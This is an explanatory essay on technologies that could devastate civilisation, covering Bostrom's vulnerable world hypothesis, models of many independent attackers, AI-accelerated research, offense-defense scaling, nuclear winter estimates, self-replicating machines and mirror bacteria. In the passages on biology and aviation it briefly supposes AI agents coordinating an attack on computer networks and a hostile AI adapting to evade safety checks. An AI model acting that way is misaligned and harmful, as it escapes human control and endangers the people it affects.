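Nielsen said that people who think the nuclear threat has passed are "confusing a lacuna for a cessation". In his account, the great powers of 1900 could cause enormous destruction but could not threaten humanity with extinction. By 1960 they plausibly could, by spending a sizeable fraction of the world's resources. By 2026, he thought, biotechnology had plausibly put world-changing destruction within reach of smaller groups at much lower cost. On this account, access to destructive power has changed more since 1960 than the severity of the worst possible disaster.

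### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) is the best-known argument of this kind. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey balls are technologies that are moderately harmful or bring both benefits and harms. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. No one has drawn a black ball yet, which the paper attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

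Bostrom counted nuclear weapons as a grey ball because a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce. In his "easy nukes" thought experiment, different laws of physics let anyone cause a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, discovers this and wants to keep it secret. To persuade his colleagues to stop publishing, he has to tell them why, which spreads the secret. If he persuades the American government to ban nuclear physics, the dismissed physicists wonder what the government is hiding, and some of them work it out.

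After the first few cities are destroyed, governments try to confiscate all glass and batteries. In Bostrom's optimistic version, people abandon cities and electricity and live under constant surveillance, and anyone who keeps forbidden materials is executed on the spot. In his pessimistic version, law and order collapse. Any society that later recovered would face the same danger as soon as it relearned how to make glass and generate electricity.

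An easy nuclear bomb in this story is no more powerful than a real one, just much easier to make. A later technology could therefore threaten civilisation more than nuclear weapons do, even if each use did no more damage. Joy had the same fear about individuals with the means of mass destruction.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what he called the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features:

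- **Limited preventive policing:** states cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to break the law, even by acts that more than 99% of the population strongly oppose.
- **Limited global governance:** the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems and protect global commons, particularly where vital national security interests are involved.
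- **Diverse motivations:** a large population of people and states has the usual wide range of human motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom called "the apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

He defined devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (1.2 billion people out of eight billion), or a fall of more than 50% in world economic output that lasts over a decade. He set the threshold well below extinction because even people who distrust surveillance might accept more of it to prevent a disaster of that size. He left open whether the hypothesis is true, but thought it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

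This low threshold makes the hypothesis less useful for comparing later technologies with nuclear weapons. A large nuclear war might kill more than 15% of humanity. If the arsenals lasted indefinitely and the yearly chance of such a war never fell below some fixed level above zero, devastation would eventually become extremely likely. Bostrom's definition has no time limit, so existing nuclear weapons might already satisfy it. He evidently meant faster devastation, since he did not count them as a black ball. The hypothesis distinguishes later technologies from nuclear weapons only if they would devastate civilisation within years or decades.

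### Four ways a technology could be a black ball

Bostrom called "easy nukes" a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual would almost certainly devastate civilisation. A weapon that is fairly hard to make can still qualify if it is destructive enough. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear device, Bostrom thought most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a biological weapon that killed billions from a single release, he thought civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

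In a Type-2a vulnerability, or "safe first strike", powerful states have both the means and the incentive to cause devastation. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986, but each superpower had long had a fairly secure second strike, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Bostrom imagined a Cold War in which submarines were easy to track and missile launches were hard to detect. The side that attacked first might have survived relatively unharmed, so leaders who didn't want to end the world might still have attacked out of fear of each other.

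In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people each gain from doing something slightly harmful, and the combined effect is devastating. In Bostrom's example, "worse global warming", the climate is several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than the real one, and the world warms by 15 or 20°C.

Bostrom used the name "surprising strangelets" for a Type-0 vulnerability, a hidden risk that leads people to destroy civilisation by accident even if they cooperate well and take ordinary care. His example was a physics experiment that turns the Earth into a strange form of matter. Physicists have calculated a negligible chance of this, but Bostrom noted that their analysis could contain a hidden flaw, as the Castle Bravo calculations did.

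Joy's main fear was close to "easy nukes" and Vinge's was close to "safe first strike". They therefore disagree partly about whether technology will spread destructive power to more people before it gives states a stronger reason to use the power they have. A new technology can also make a first strike safe without being a weapon, as better sensors for tracking submarines would. The resulting war would still be nuclear.

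The urn metaphor makes a black ball look unavoidable, because anyone who keeps drawing will eventually draw every ball. Nielsen rejected this for advanced technology, arguing that the number of possible designs grows so quickly that people will only ever invent a tiny fraction of them, so their institutions and ideas affect which dangers they find. Bostrom also amended the metaphor by supposing that the balls' textures give clues to their colour and that elastic bands tie some balls together.

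The large number of possible designs gives less protection against a weapon so simple that many lines of research would lead to it. Nielsen called such weapons "recipes for ruin" and thought it very likely that superintelligence would find some. He acknowledged that people with different kinds of expertise have very different intuitions about this. No known example settles the matter, and someone who discovered one might have good reasons not to publish it.

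### The remedies and the danger of surveillance

Bostrom considered restricting technology, changing people's motives, making policing far more effective and greatly strengthening global governance. He rejected a general halt to technology because it would require people nearly everywhere to stop inventing, and because permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. Changing motives might help with a "safe first strike", where only a few states have to become more peaceful, but it would do little about "easy nukes", where a tiny number of remaining attackers could be enough to devastate civilisation. He concluded that general protection would require both policing and global governance.

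For policing, he described a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to human officers, who can question the wearer or send police. He calculated that the system would cost $140 a person each year, less than 1% of world economic output.

Such a system would itself be dangerous. Bostrom acknowledged that it could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government that came under the sway of a harmful ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Even if the officials who built the system left it off, their successors could switch it on. He also noted that the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments' strong control over their own populations, so better surveillance at home might make a "safe first strike" more likely. He did not judge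 whether the benefits outweigh these dangers.

The surveillance objection is stronger when the aim is to avoid existential catastrophe, because permanent tyranny would itself be an existential catastrophe. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a devastating attack and civilisation would recover from nine such attacks out of ten, so the existential risk is 1%. If universal surveillance cuts the chance of an attack to 1% but brings a 2% chance of permanent tyranny, it prevents many deaths but more than doubles the existential risk, to 2.1%. These figures are invented, and a high enough chance of an unrecoverable attack would reverse the result.

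Bostrom argued that if governments wait until a specific danger appears, they could have only days or hours between its discovery and the first attack, while a reliable surveillance system would take years to build. He added that the superpowers spent decades under an obvious nuclear threat and removed only part of it.

Nielsen agreed that surveillance is important in fire, aviation and nuclear safety, but he did not want a system that relied on trusting its operators. He pointed to methods that reveal only what an inspector needs to know. Some would let companies screen orders for genetic material without decrypting them, and others would let nuclear inspectors check a claim without learning the secrets behind it. These methods work best where dangerous activity passes through a few points that people can monitor, so they would not stop someone in Bostrom's story from making a bomb with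 glass and a battery.

### When many people could end civilisation

A short calculation shows why the number of people with destructive power matters so much. Suppose that N people could each end civilisation, and that each has a probability p of doing so in any given year. If they act independently, the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^N, so the yearly risk is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

When N × p is small, the yearly risk is very close to N × p. The table gives some illustrative values.

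| People able to end civilisation (N) | Yearly chance for each (p) | Yearly risk | Chance of surviving 100 years | Median survival time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 90% | 690 years |
| 10,000 | 1 in a million | 1% | 37% | 69 years |
| 100,000 | 1 in a million | 9.5% | 0.005% | 7 years |
| 1 million | 1 in a million | 63% | practically zero | 8 months |
| 1 million | 1 in a billion | 0.1% | 90% | 690 years |

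The small number of nuclear-armed states is one of the main protections against nuclear war. A technology that removed this protection would need to be much less tempting to use, or much easier to stop, to be as safe. For example, a world with a million dangerous people is as safe as one with ten dangerous governments if each person is 100,000 times less likely to act than each government.

The physician John Sotos (2019) built a model on this reasoning in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*. In the model, E is the number of people able to end civilisation and P is the yearly chance that each one does so. The probability of surviving y years is then (1 − P)^(Ey), and the median survival time is about 0.7/(EP) years. Sotos counted authors in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, to get an idea of how many people might have the necessary skills. He estimated that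 human civilisation has a median survival time of decades to centuries, even on optimistic assumptions about people's motives.

Sotos assumed that the people act independently, that E and P stay constant and that the weapon never fails. The result is very sensitive to these assumptions. If only one attempt in a hundred would succeed, the median survival time is a hundred times longer. It is a thousand times longer if only one in a thousand of the people he counted could make such a weapon, and publishing research in a field is poor evidence that someone could use it to end civilisation.

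He also assumed that the weapon is possible. If there is a 50% chance that no such weapon can exist, the probability of surviving this danger never falls below 50%, no matter how many people study biology or for how long. The model is useful for estimating how quickly the danger would grow if a cheap and reliable weapon existed, but not for determining whether one could exist.

Sotos and Bostrom differ on how much it would help to reduce the number of people who want to cause a disaster. In Sotos's model, halving the chance that each person acts doubles the median survival time. Bostrom guessed that halving the "apocalyptic residual", his term for the people who would destroy civilisation if they could, would reduce the risk from "easy nukes" technologies by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take. Suppose the number needed could be anywhere from one to 10,000,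 with each tenfold range equally likely. If 10,000 people have the means and the motive, devastation is certain, and with 5,000 its probability is still 92.5%. Halving the number of potential attackers would delay the disaster if a single attack were enough, but it would rarely prevent it.

The same arithmetic applies to people who mean well. If 100 researchers know a dangerous fact and each has an independent 3% chance of deciding that the public should have it, there is a 95% chance that somebody will publish it. Bostrom and his colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. When enough people can each take an irreversible step alone, somebody probably will, even if nearly everyone thinks it unwise.

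### A century of progress in a decade

Faster discovery could increase the number of people with dangerous abilities before governments had time to respond. In a March 2025 paper for Forethought, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argued from the growth of research effort that AI could bring a century of progress in a decade. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They estimated that the research work AI could do was growing at least 25-fold a year, about tenfold from greater efficiency and 2.5-fold from additional computing power. Once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort would therefore begin to grow far faster than it ever has.

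MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that making a century of progress in a decade would require about 600 times as much research effort by the end of the decade. Their model accounts for discoveries getting harder to make and for researchers working in parallel duplicating each other's efforts. They raised the requirement to 10,000 times to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. In their conservative scenario, research effort grows fivefold a year for ten years, a nearly ten-million-fold increase.

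That is a large margin, but it helps only if extra thinking can replace experiments. Adding researchers will not shorten a trial that has to run for five years. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected mathematics, computer science and computational biology to speed up most, and drug development and high-energy physics to lag. They argued that overall progress could still be very fast even if some fields hardly moved. This is a good argument about overall progress, but the pace of a dangerous technology depends on the experiments and materials it requires.

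To show what faster progress might be like, "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" compresses the events of 1925 to 2025 into ten years. In that timeline, the first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert later wrote of the real crisis that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have taken a different and much riskier course.

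People and institutions would not speed up tenfold along with the technology. Forethought gives the example of the US drug regulator, which held a key meeting on the first COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the trial results were announced. One possible reason is a rule that the agency must publish notice of such meetings at least 15 days ahead. If technology advanced ten times faster, the same month would bring as much technological change as ten months do now.

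MacAskill and Moorhouse thought AI advisers might help governments decide faster, but that human brains and official schedules would still limit how fast. They expected the yearly risk of a global catastrophe to be significantly higher for many years. They did not claim that fast progress is worse overall than slow progress. Economists have built models to study whether faster growth raises or lowers the total risk.

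Rapid growth could also increase the nuclear threat. The explosive power of the world's weapons grew about ten-thousandfold between 1925 and its peak in the 1980s. If robots and factories that build more of themselves made the world's industry a thousand times larger, governments could build far larger arsenals than they did during the Cold War.

### Evidence from biology and aviation

Biology offers a partial test of this argument, because AI has already sped up some biological research. Forethought's paper cites AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. In some ways, this did the work of millions of researcher-years of experiments. Nielsen wrote in 2026 that such models were becoming useful for designing proteins but still had significant limits.

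AlphaFold makes Nielsen's worry more pressing because it shows that AI can very quickly produce useful knowledge in a field that could also yield weapons. But it does not show that weapons are advancing at the same rate. A new biological weapon would have to work in living bodies, and a new bomb would still require materials that are hard to get. Nielsen reported that work on designing viruses lagged behind work on proteins, and that experts disagreed sharply about whether AI would ever design biology to order. Dangerous technologies made almost entirely of information, such as hacking tools, are the most likely to speed up first.

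The many-actors calculation treats each actor's decision as independent, so it could be misleading if AI agents used such tools on their own initiative. If 1,000 independent agents each had a one-in-a-million chance of attacking a computer network, an attack by hundreds of them at once would be practically impossible. But agents that communicate or share the same training could all attack at once. Disasters might then be rarer than the calculation suggests, but much larger. Such an attack would be a loss of control, whereas Nielsen was mainly concerned with what people could do with AI that worked as intended.

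Technology can also become much safer. Nielsen noted that airline deaths per passenger have fallen about fiftyfold in 50 years. He thought companies have strong reasons to prevent harm that their customers notice quickly, but much weaker reasons when the harm is slow or falls on other people. Human attackers or a hostile AI might also adapt to evade safety checks, unlike a crack in an aircraft.

Safeguards that have to work against opponents are a better test, and their results are more modest. The Arc Institute left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of the training data for Evo 2, its biological AI model. The model was very poor at generating viruses that infect humans, but its developers warned that further training might undo this protection.

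### Whether defence can keep up

Nielsen and Bostrom feared that destruction would remain easier than protection. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked who benefits when attackers and defenders both invest more. In their simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, rising investment favours the attacker at first and the defender later.

Their cyberattack model is the easiest to follow. Suppose a system contains V unknown flaws, and that each unit of effort finds one of them at random. The defender repairs every flaw that it finds. If the attacker puts in A units of effort and the defender D, neither of them more than V, the attacker can expect to end up with

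A × (V − D)/V

usable flaws. Let V be 10, and let both sides always make the same effort. With one unit each, the attacker can expect 0.9 usable flaws. With five units each, the figure rises to 2.5, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. With nine units each it falls back to 0.9, because the defender has repaired nearly everything, and with ten it is zero.

Invasions follow a similar pattern. A wall along a whole border is far more than twice as useful as a wall along half of it, because an attacker can go round the shorter wall. Garfinkel and Dafoe gave the example of France's Maginot Line, which did not cover the border with Belgium. In general, the defender benefits from growth once it can cover nearly every possible point of attack, provided that it has the advantage wherever the two sides are evenly matched.

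They thought defence against drone swarms might meet these conditions, but that missile defence probably would not. A nuclear attacker can keep adding warheads aimed at the same city, and even a few that get through would destroy it. More investment on both sides therefore gives little reason to expect defence to remove the nuclear threat.

It is uncertain whether biology is more like software or missiles. A society can spend far more on protection than any small group can on an attack, which is an advantage in these models. But a company can send a software repair to millions of computers almost at once, while a vaccine must be tested and manufactured before it reaches anyone. The cyberattack model also leaves out new flaws that appear during the contest. Most importantly, the attacker does best in the middle stage, when both sides have improved but the defender has not yet covered everything.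 If a single successful attack could end civilisation, people might not survive to benefit from the later stage.

Differential technological development is an attempt to shorten that dangerous middle period. Bostrom argued that even if people will eventually invent everything possible, they would be safer if each defence arrived before the weapon it protects against. He suggested discouraging research into cheaper uranium enrichment, which would make bombs easier to build but save little on nuclear power. He wanted more work on air filtration and monitoring disease outbreaks. Nielsen suggested that if biological disasters became common, societies might protect whole buildings against them, much as they have against fire.

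If basic knowledge leads to both cures and weapons, as Nielsen argues, funders cannot speed up one without the other while the research is still basic. They have more control later, when engineers are developing a specific product such as an air filter. Bostrom warned that changing the order of inventions offers no lasting solution if attackers still have the advantage after both sides have developed everything they can.

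Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a related approach in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). He called it "d/acc", where the "d" stands for "defensive", "decentralised" and "democratic". He wanted to speed up technologies that help people protect themselves, such as clean indoor air and secure software, without giving a central authority more power over them. This avoids much of the danger in Bostrom's Panopticon, but it would leave the apocalyptic residual free to keep trying to destroy civilisation, so the defences would have to work against every attempt.

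Some defensive technologies can make an attack more likely. MacAskill and Moorhouse warned that a nuclear-armed state with an effective missile defence could strike first without fearing retaliation. They also warned that a leading power that expected its rivals to build such a defence might feel pressure to attack before they finished it.

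## Physical estimates of nuclear war and of self-replicating weapons

Physics can partly test the claim that later weapons could do more damage than a nuclear war. Scientists can estimate the effects of nuclear war using evidence from two bombed cities, about 2,000 test explosions and four decades of climate modelling. Estimates for self-replicating weapons rest only on calculations about machines that nobody has built.

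### The arsenals of 2026

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of these were available for military use, including 4,012 deployed with missiles and aircraft. Between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. The world total is far below its 1980s peak and still falling, because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads. But the usable stockpile rose in 2025 for the ninth year in a row, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026).

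Governments keep the yields of many warheads secret, so any total is approximate. If the usable warheads average 200 kilotons, their combined yield is about 1,950 megatons, or 130,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The worst natural disasters have released far more energy. The asteroid that struck Mexico 66 million years ago released roughly 100 million megatons, about 50,000 times the combined yield of these warheads.

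Blast, heat and radiation kill people near each explosion or downwind of it. The main danger to people on other continents would come from burning cities.

### From burning cities to famine

The flash from a nuclear explosion can ignite materials kilometres away, and the blast starts more fires among the wreckage. Where there is enough fuel, separate fires can merge into a firestorm, which draws in air from every side and drives a single column of smoke upwards. Second World War bombing suggests that a firestorm needs more than 4 grams of fuel per square centimetre, a threshold cited in *Upper Atmosphere Smoke Injection from Large Areal Fires* (Redfern, Lundquist and colleagues, 2020).

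The height of the smoke matters because rain and other processes clear most particles from the lower atmosphere within about a week. The stratosphere, which begins between 7 and 20 kilometres up depending on latitude, is so dry that smoke can stay there for years. Soot also absorbs sunlight, which warms the surrounding air and lifts the soot higher.

Congress ordered a review of this research, which appeared as the US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). In the models that the National Academies compared, each million tonnes of soot in the stratosphere cut the sunlight reaching the ground by about 2.7 watts per square metre. Five million tonnes would therefore block about 13.5 watts, or roughly 7% of the average. The effect levels off with larger amounts, because the soot already there has absorbed much of the light. The committee fitted a curve to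 these cases, in which the change in sunlight from m million tonnes of soot is approximately

124 × e^(−0.0276m) − 123 watts per square metre.

Fifty million tonnes of soot would block about 92 watts of sunlight and 100 million tonnes about 115, so doubling the soot would increase the loss by only a quarter. Land would start to cool within a few months, while the oceans would cool much more slowly. The cooling would be greatest two to four years after the war.

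Lili Xia and colleagues (2022) ran a climate model with six different amounts of soot from nuclear war, then used the resulting weather to model sea fishing and the growth of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat. With 5 million tonnes of soot, farmland cooled by up to 1.5°C and the calories from these crops fell by 7% over the first five years. With 150 million tonnes, farmland cooled by almost 15°C and the crops yielded about 90% fewer calories three to four years after the war. The table gives four of the six scenarios.

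| War | Warheads on urban targets | Soot (million tonnes) | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan | 250 of 50 kilotons | 27 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| India and Pakistan | 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States, its allies and Russia | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

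In these scenarios, famine threatens nine to fifteen times as many people as the explosions kill. Most of the people at risk live in countries that no bomb has hit.

The figures in the last column depend heavily on how people respond. Xia's team assumed that international trade in food would stop, that people would eat half the grain now fed to livestock, and that farmers would not switch to hardier crops or greenhouses. Under the most hopeful assumptions, with food shared equally across the world, no household waste and all the livestock grain going to people, even the 47-million-tonne case left enough food for everybody. The team also left out several things that would make matters worse, including shortages of fuel and fertiliser, radioactive contamination and damage to the ozone layer.

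### How much soot would reach the stratosphere

Climate scientists largely agree that tens of millions of tonnes of soot in the stratosphere would cause severe cooling, but they disagree about whether burning cities would put that much there.

Jon Reisner and colleagues (2018), at Los Alamos National Laboratory, simulated one explosion over part of Atlanta and used the result to estimate the effects of a regional war. They concluded that most of the smoke would stay in the lower atmosphere and that the risk of serious cooling was small. Critics, including some of Xia's co-authors, replied that the team had chosen an area around a country club with little to burn. They estimated the fuel there at 0.14 grams per square centimetre, far below the wartime threshold for a firestorm. The Los Alamos team then simulated a much heavier load of about 73 grams. This produced a firestorm in their model,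 but they maintained that little of its soot would reach the stratosphere.

Reisner's simulation also assumed dry air. Redfern and colleagues simulated fires with radii of 2 and 4 kilometres in different winds and humidities. Moisture made the largest difference, because water vapour releases heat as it condenses, which lifts the smoke higher. Strong winds kept the smoke lower. These results suggest that the Los Alamos team's choice of weather kept its simulated smoke lower, but they do not settle how much soot would rise from a real city. Redfern's model simulated burning logging debris instead of buildings, and it left out the rain that removes smoke and the sunlight that lifts it. Owen Toon, who co-wrote the study, is also among the critics of the Los Alamos work.

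Wildfires provide a natural test of how smoke from a nuclear war might behave. *The 2019/20 Australian wildfires generated a persistent smoke-charged vortex* (2020) tracked the fires' smoke by satellite and found that sunlight lifted the carbon-rich part from 15 to 35 kilometres. The National Academies estimated that about a quarter of the fires' smoke particles reached the stratosphere, though the uncertainty was almost as large as the estimate. The fires are good evidence that sunlight can lift smoke, but weaker evidence for how long smoke from a nuclear war would last, since most of the Australian plume stayed below about 22 kilometres. Only about 2.5% of the plume was black carbon, the part that absorbs sunlight best, while some nuclear simulations have assumed that all the smoke would be black carbon.

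Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, points out that scientists largely divide by employer, with those at universities tending to find severe effects and those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons tending to question them. He argues that the laboratories have an interest in the answer, because an attack that ruined the attacker's own harvests would be a poor strategy. That interest does not show that their calculations are wrong, however, and the split is not complete. A 2020 study led by Benjamin Wagman of Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, found that climate effects were negligible for weak fires but grew with fire intensity.

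The National Academies did no modelling of their own and did not say which side was right, but they proposed smaller wars for future studies. Their largest scenario assumes that each side would use about half its stockpile, for a total of 2,000 warheads, and includes targets outside cities. Xia's largest scenario has 4,400 warheads on urban targets, more than all the world's armed forces had deployed in January 2026. The figure of 5 billion deaths is therefore better understood as a severe case than as the expected result of a war between the United States and Russia.

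Uncertainty also compounds along the chain. If estimates of the fuel burned, the soot it produces, the share that reaches the stratosphere and the harvest lost were each wrong by a factor of two in the same direction, the final answer would be wrong by a factor of sixteen. The National Academies found the largest gaps in knowledge at the start of the chain, in how a war would be fought and how cities would burn, and at the end, in how societies would respond. They recommended that research groups run the same scenarios through different models. A United Nations panel expects to publish an assessment in 2027.

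### Why billions of deaths would not mean extinction

Most analysts who accept Xia's figures don't expect nuclear war to cause extinction, although a famine that killed 5 billion people would be by far the worst disaster in history. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) reviewed the possible causes of extinction in *Extinction of the human species* and judged that a nuclear war was unlikely to kill everyone directly. For humans to go extinct, virtually all of them would have to die in every environment they inhabit, or at least so many that the survivors could not sustain themselves and reproduce. If 99% of a population of eight billion died, 80 million people would remain, roughly as many as were alive 3,000 years ago.

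Geography also makes extinction less likely. All the National Academies' scenarios take place in the Northern Hemisphere, where the nuclear-armed states are. The Southern Hemisphere would receive soot later and has more ocean to moderate its temperature. *No Place to Hide?*, a study of how different regions would fare in global catastrophes, notes that many remote islands are unlikely to be targets. In Xia's model, Australia had enough food even with 150 million tonnes of soot, partly because its spring wheat did well in the cooler weather. New Zealand also suffered less than most countries. Xia's team warned that both might have to cope with many refugees.

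The cooling would also be temporary. In the models, it peaks within a few years and fades over roughly a decade. Some effects could last longer. In one simulation of the 150-million-tonne case, the world lost up to three quarters of its ozone, which exposed survivors to more ultraviolet light as the smoke cleared.

None of this shows that civilisation would recover. The climate models do not include the loss of skills and industry, or of the trade that supplies medicines and spare parts. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins thought that a nuclear war would severely weaken humanity's ability to deal with other threats, so a later epidemic or a second war might complete the collapse of civilisation.

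### Drexler's doubling replicator

Nuclear war needs thousands of warheads to reach this scale. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler imagined a weapon that would start with one machine. His replicator contains about a billion atoms and handles a million of them a second, so it can build a copy of itself in 1,000 seconds, or nearly 17 minutes. The copy then starts building too. After t seconds, the number of machines is

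N = 2^(t/1000).

If the number of machines doubles every 1,000 seconds, a single machine becomes 2^36, or about 69 billion, in ten hours. If they are made of carbon, they weigh little more than a milligram altogether, so nobody would notice them without looking. Their total mass would become far larger over the next day if they kept doubling.

| Time | Doublings | Combined mass |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 36 | About 1.4 milligrams |
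| 18 hours | 66 | About 1.5 tonnes |
| 29 hours | 105 | About 0.8 trillion tonnes, close to the dry mass of all living things |
| 38 hours | 138 | More than the Earth |

Drexler did not expect replication to reach the amounts in the last rows. He imagined his replicator in a bottle of chemicals, and pointed out that the chemicals would run out long before then.

A replicator's doubling time alone is a poor guide to how far it will spread, as ordinary bacteria show. Some can divide every 20 minutes in ideal conditions. At that rate, a single bacterium's descendants would outweigh the Earth in less than two days. This has never happened in more than three billion years, because bacteria run out of food, freeze, dry out or get eaten.

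### Where the growth stops

The first limit is access to raw materials. A machine in the middle of a growing colony is soon surrounded by other machines, so only those at the edge can keep copying. The colony then grows only as fast as its edge advances, however quickly each machine could copy itself with ample materials. Wind could carry machines to new places, but a steady wind of 10 metres a second would take 23 days to carry them halfway round the world. For replicators to reduce the biosphere to dust in days, as Drexler warned they might, they would have to travel faster than this, or an attacker would have to release them in many places at once.

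Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, made the most detailed study of these limits in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators* (2000). "Ecophagy" was his word for consuming the environment. He assumed that turning living matter into machines would take about 100 million joules per kilogram, because the replicators would have to break strong chemical bonds and make new ones.

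Sunlight could supply this energy only slowly. Each square metre of the Earth receives roughly 200 watts, averaged over day and night. Even a perfectly efficient machine would need about six days to collect enough energy from one square metre to build a kilogram of copies. Once the machines had covered the ground, growth would be steady instead of exponential.

Machines that got their energy by burning the material they consumed could work faster, but they would give off more heat. Freitas calculated that replicators would need around 20 months to consume the biosphere if they were to warm the planet by only about 4°C. A rough check supports this estimate. The dry mass of living things is about 10^15 kilograms, so at 100 million joules per kilogram, consuming it would use 10^23 joules. Spread over 20 months and the surface of the Earth, this is 3.7 watts per square metre, about the same as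 the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. The rate of heat release would rise in proportion to the replicators' speed.

Freitas thought the heat mattered mainly because it would reveal the machines. He recommended that satellites continuously monitor the Earth's surface in infrared, and that researchers start developing countermeasures long before anyone could build a replicator. He also considered machines that would not consume living things, such as airborne replicators that would use sunlight and carbon dioxide and might block the light plants need. He concluded that vigilant monitoring could detect every kind he examined early enough for people to respond.

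That conclusion is less reassuring than the physics behind it. Detecting replicators is much easier than destroying them, and Freitas had no working defence to cite. During exponential growth, most of the damage comes at the end. When the machines had consumed 1% of their food, fewer than seven doublings would remain. They could kill everyone without consuming the rest, since people would starve once the crops were gone. Under his limits, the disaster would probably take months or years instead of two days. That would leave time for a defence, but people would still have to develop one.

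### Whether anyone could build a replicator

All these calculations assume that the machine can exist. Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that it cannot. To control a chemical reaction, he wrote, a machine would have to hold many neighbouring atoms at once, and there was no room for that many "fingers". He also argued that the atoms would stick to the fingers, so the machine could not release them in the right place.

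Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would bring reactive molecules together in the right position, much as ribosomes in living cells do when they build proteins. In an exchange that *Chemical & Engineering News* published in 2003, Smalley answered that ribosomes and enzymes work in water and cannot make materials such as steel or crystalline silicon. Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, because cells do build complicated structures one molecule at a time. But cells do not prove that the hard, dry machines he had designed from diamond-like materials would work.

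The physicist Richard Jones raised a more practical difficulty in *Soft Machines* (2004). At the scale of molecules, heat constantly shakes everything, surfaces stick together and water behaves like treacle. These conditions hinder rigid gears and bearings, but living cells make use of them. A cell's proteins fold into shape and bind to their partners because they are soft and constantly jostled. Jones expected advanced nanotechnology to look more like biology than like a miniature factory. If he is right, replicators would probably share some of the weaknesses of living things, such as dependence on water and a narrow range of temperatures.

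In 2006 the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such manufacturing might become. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, examined the risks in 2015 and found little agreement about whether the technology was feasible, how to develop it or when, if ever, it might arrive.

Drexler later changed his mind about the danger of accidents. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), he and Chris Phoenix argued that useful molecular manufacturing would not need replicators that could live in the wild. A desktop factory could hold its tools in fixed positions, run on purified chemicals and mains electricity, and build parts for another factory when its owner asked. It could no more escape and reproduce on its own than a printer could. A free-living replicator would also need to move about, find and digest food, and carry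 its own instructions, which would make it worse at manufacturing. Someone would have to build one deliberately, and doing so would be difficult. This argument greatly weakens the fear of an accident but does little to reduce the risk of a deliberate attack. Phoenix and Drexler were more worried that governments would use the factories to mass-produce ordinary weapons, which is close to Drexler's older argument about conquest.

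Researchers can do some of what he described. They have moved single atoms with scanning probe microscopes since 1989, and they can design proteins and fold DNA into chosen shapes. But a microscope that places atoms one at a time is far too slow to build even a speck of dust. The devices that come closest to copying themselves depend on parts that people have prepared. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins described atomically precise manufacturing in 2025 as theorised but not yet developed. No one has demonstrated a machine that can gather raw materials from the natural environment and turn them into a working copy of itself.

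### Mirror life

Living cells already do this, so mirror life is a nearer danger than Drexler's machines. Mirror life, which worried Amodei, consists of organisms with mirror-image molecules. In December 2024, Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists called in *Science* for a stop to research towards mirror bacteria. Some of them had hoped to create mirror cells themselves.

They feared that immune systems would often fail to recognise such a bacterium, and that the viruses and microbes that limit ordinary bacteria could not attack it. It might then spread through the environment and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. A pandemic virus usually depends on a few host species, and people can avoid it by isolating themselves. An organism that persisted in soil and water and infected crops as well as people would be much harder to avoid.

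Mirror bacteria would face the same limits of food, energy and transport as other replicators, and they might find less to eat than ordinary bacteria do. But they could do great harm without converting much of the biosphere into copies of themselves, because a tiny mass of bacteria can kill a person. The main uncertainties are whether they could thrive outside a laboratory and how many species they could infect, and nobody can safely test either on a living mirror bacterium. In 2024, the scientists who gave the warning thought making one was at least a decade away and would need large investments, so governments have a chance to prevent it that they never had with nuclear weapons.

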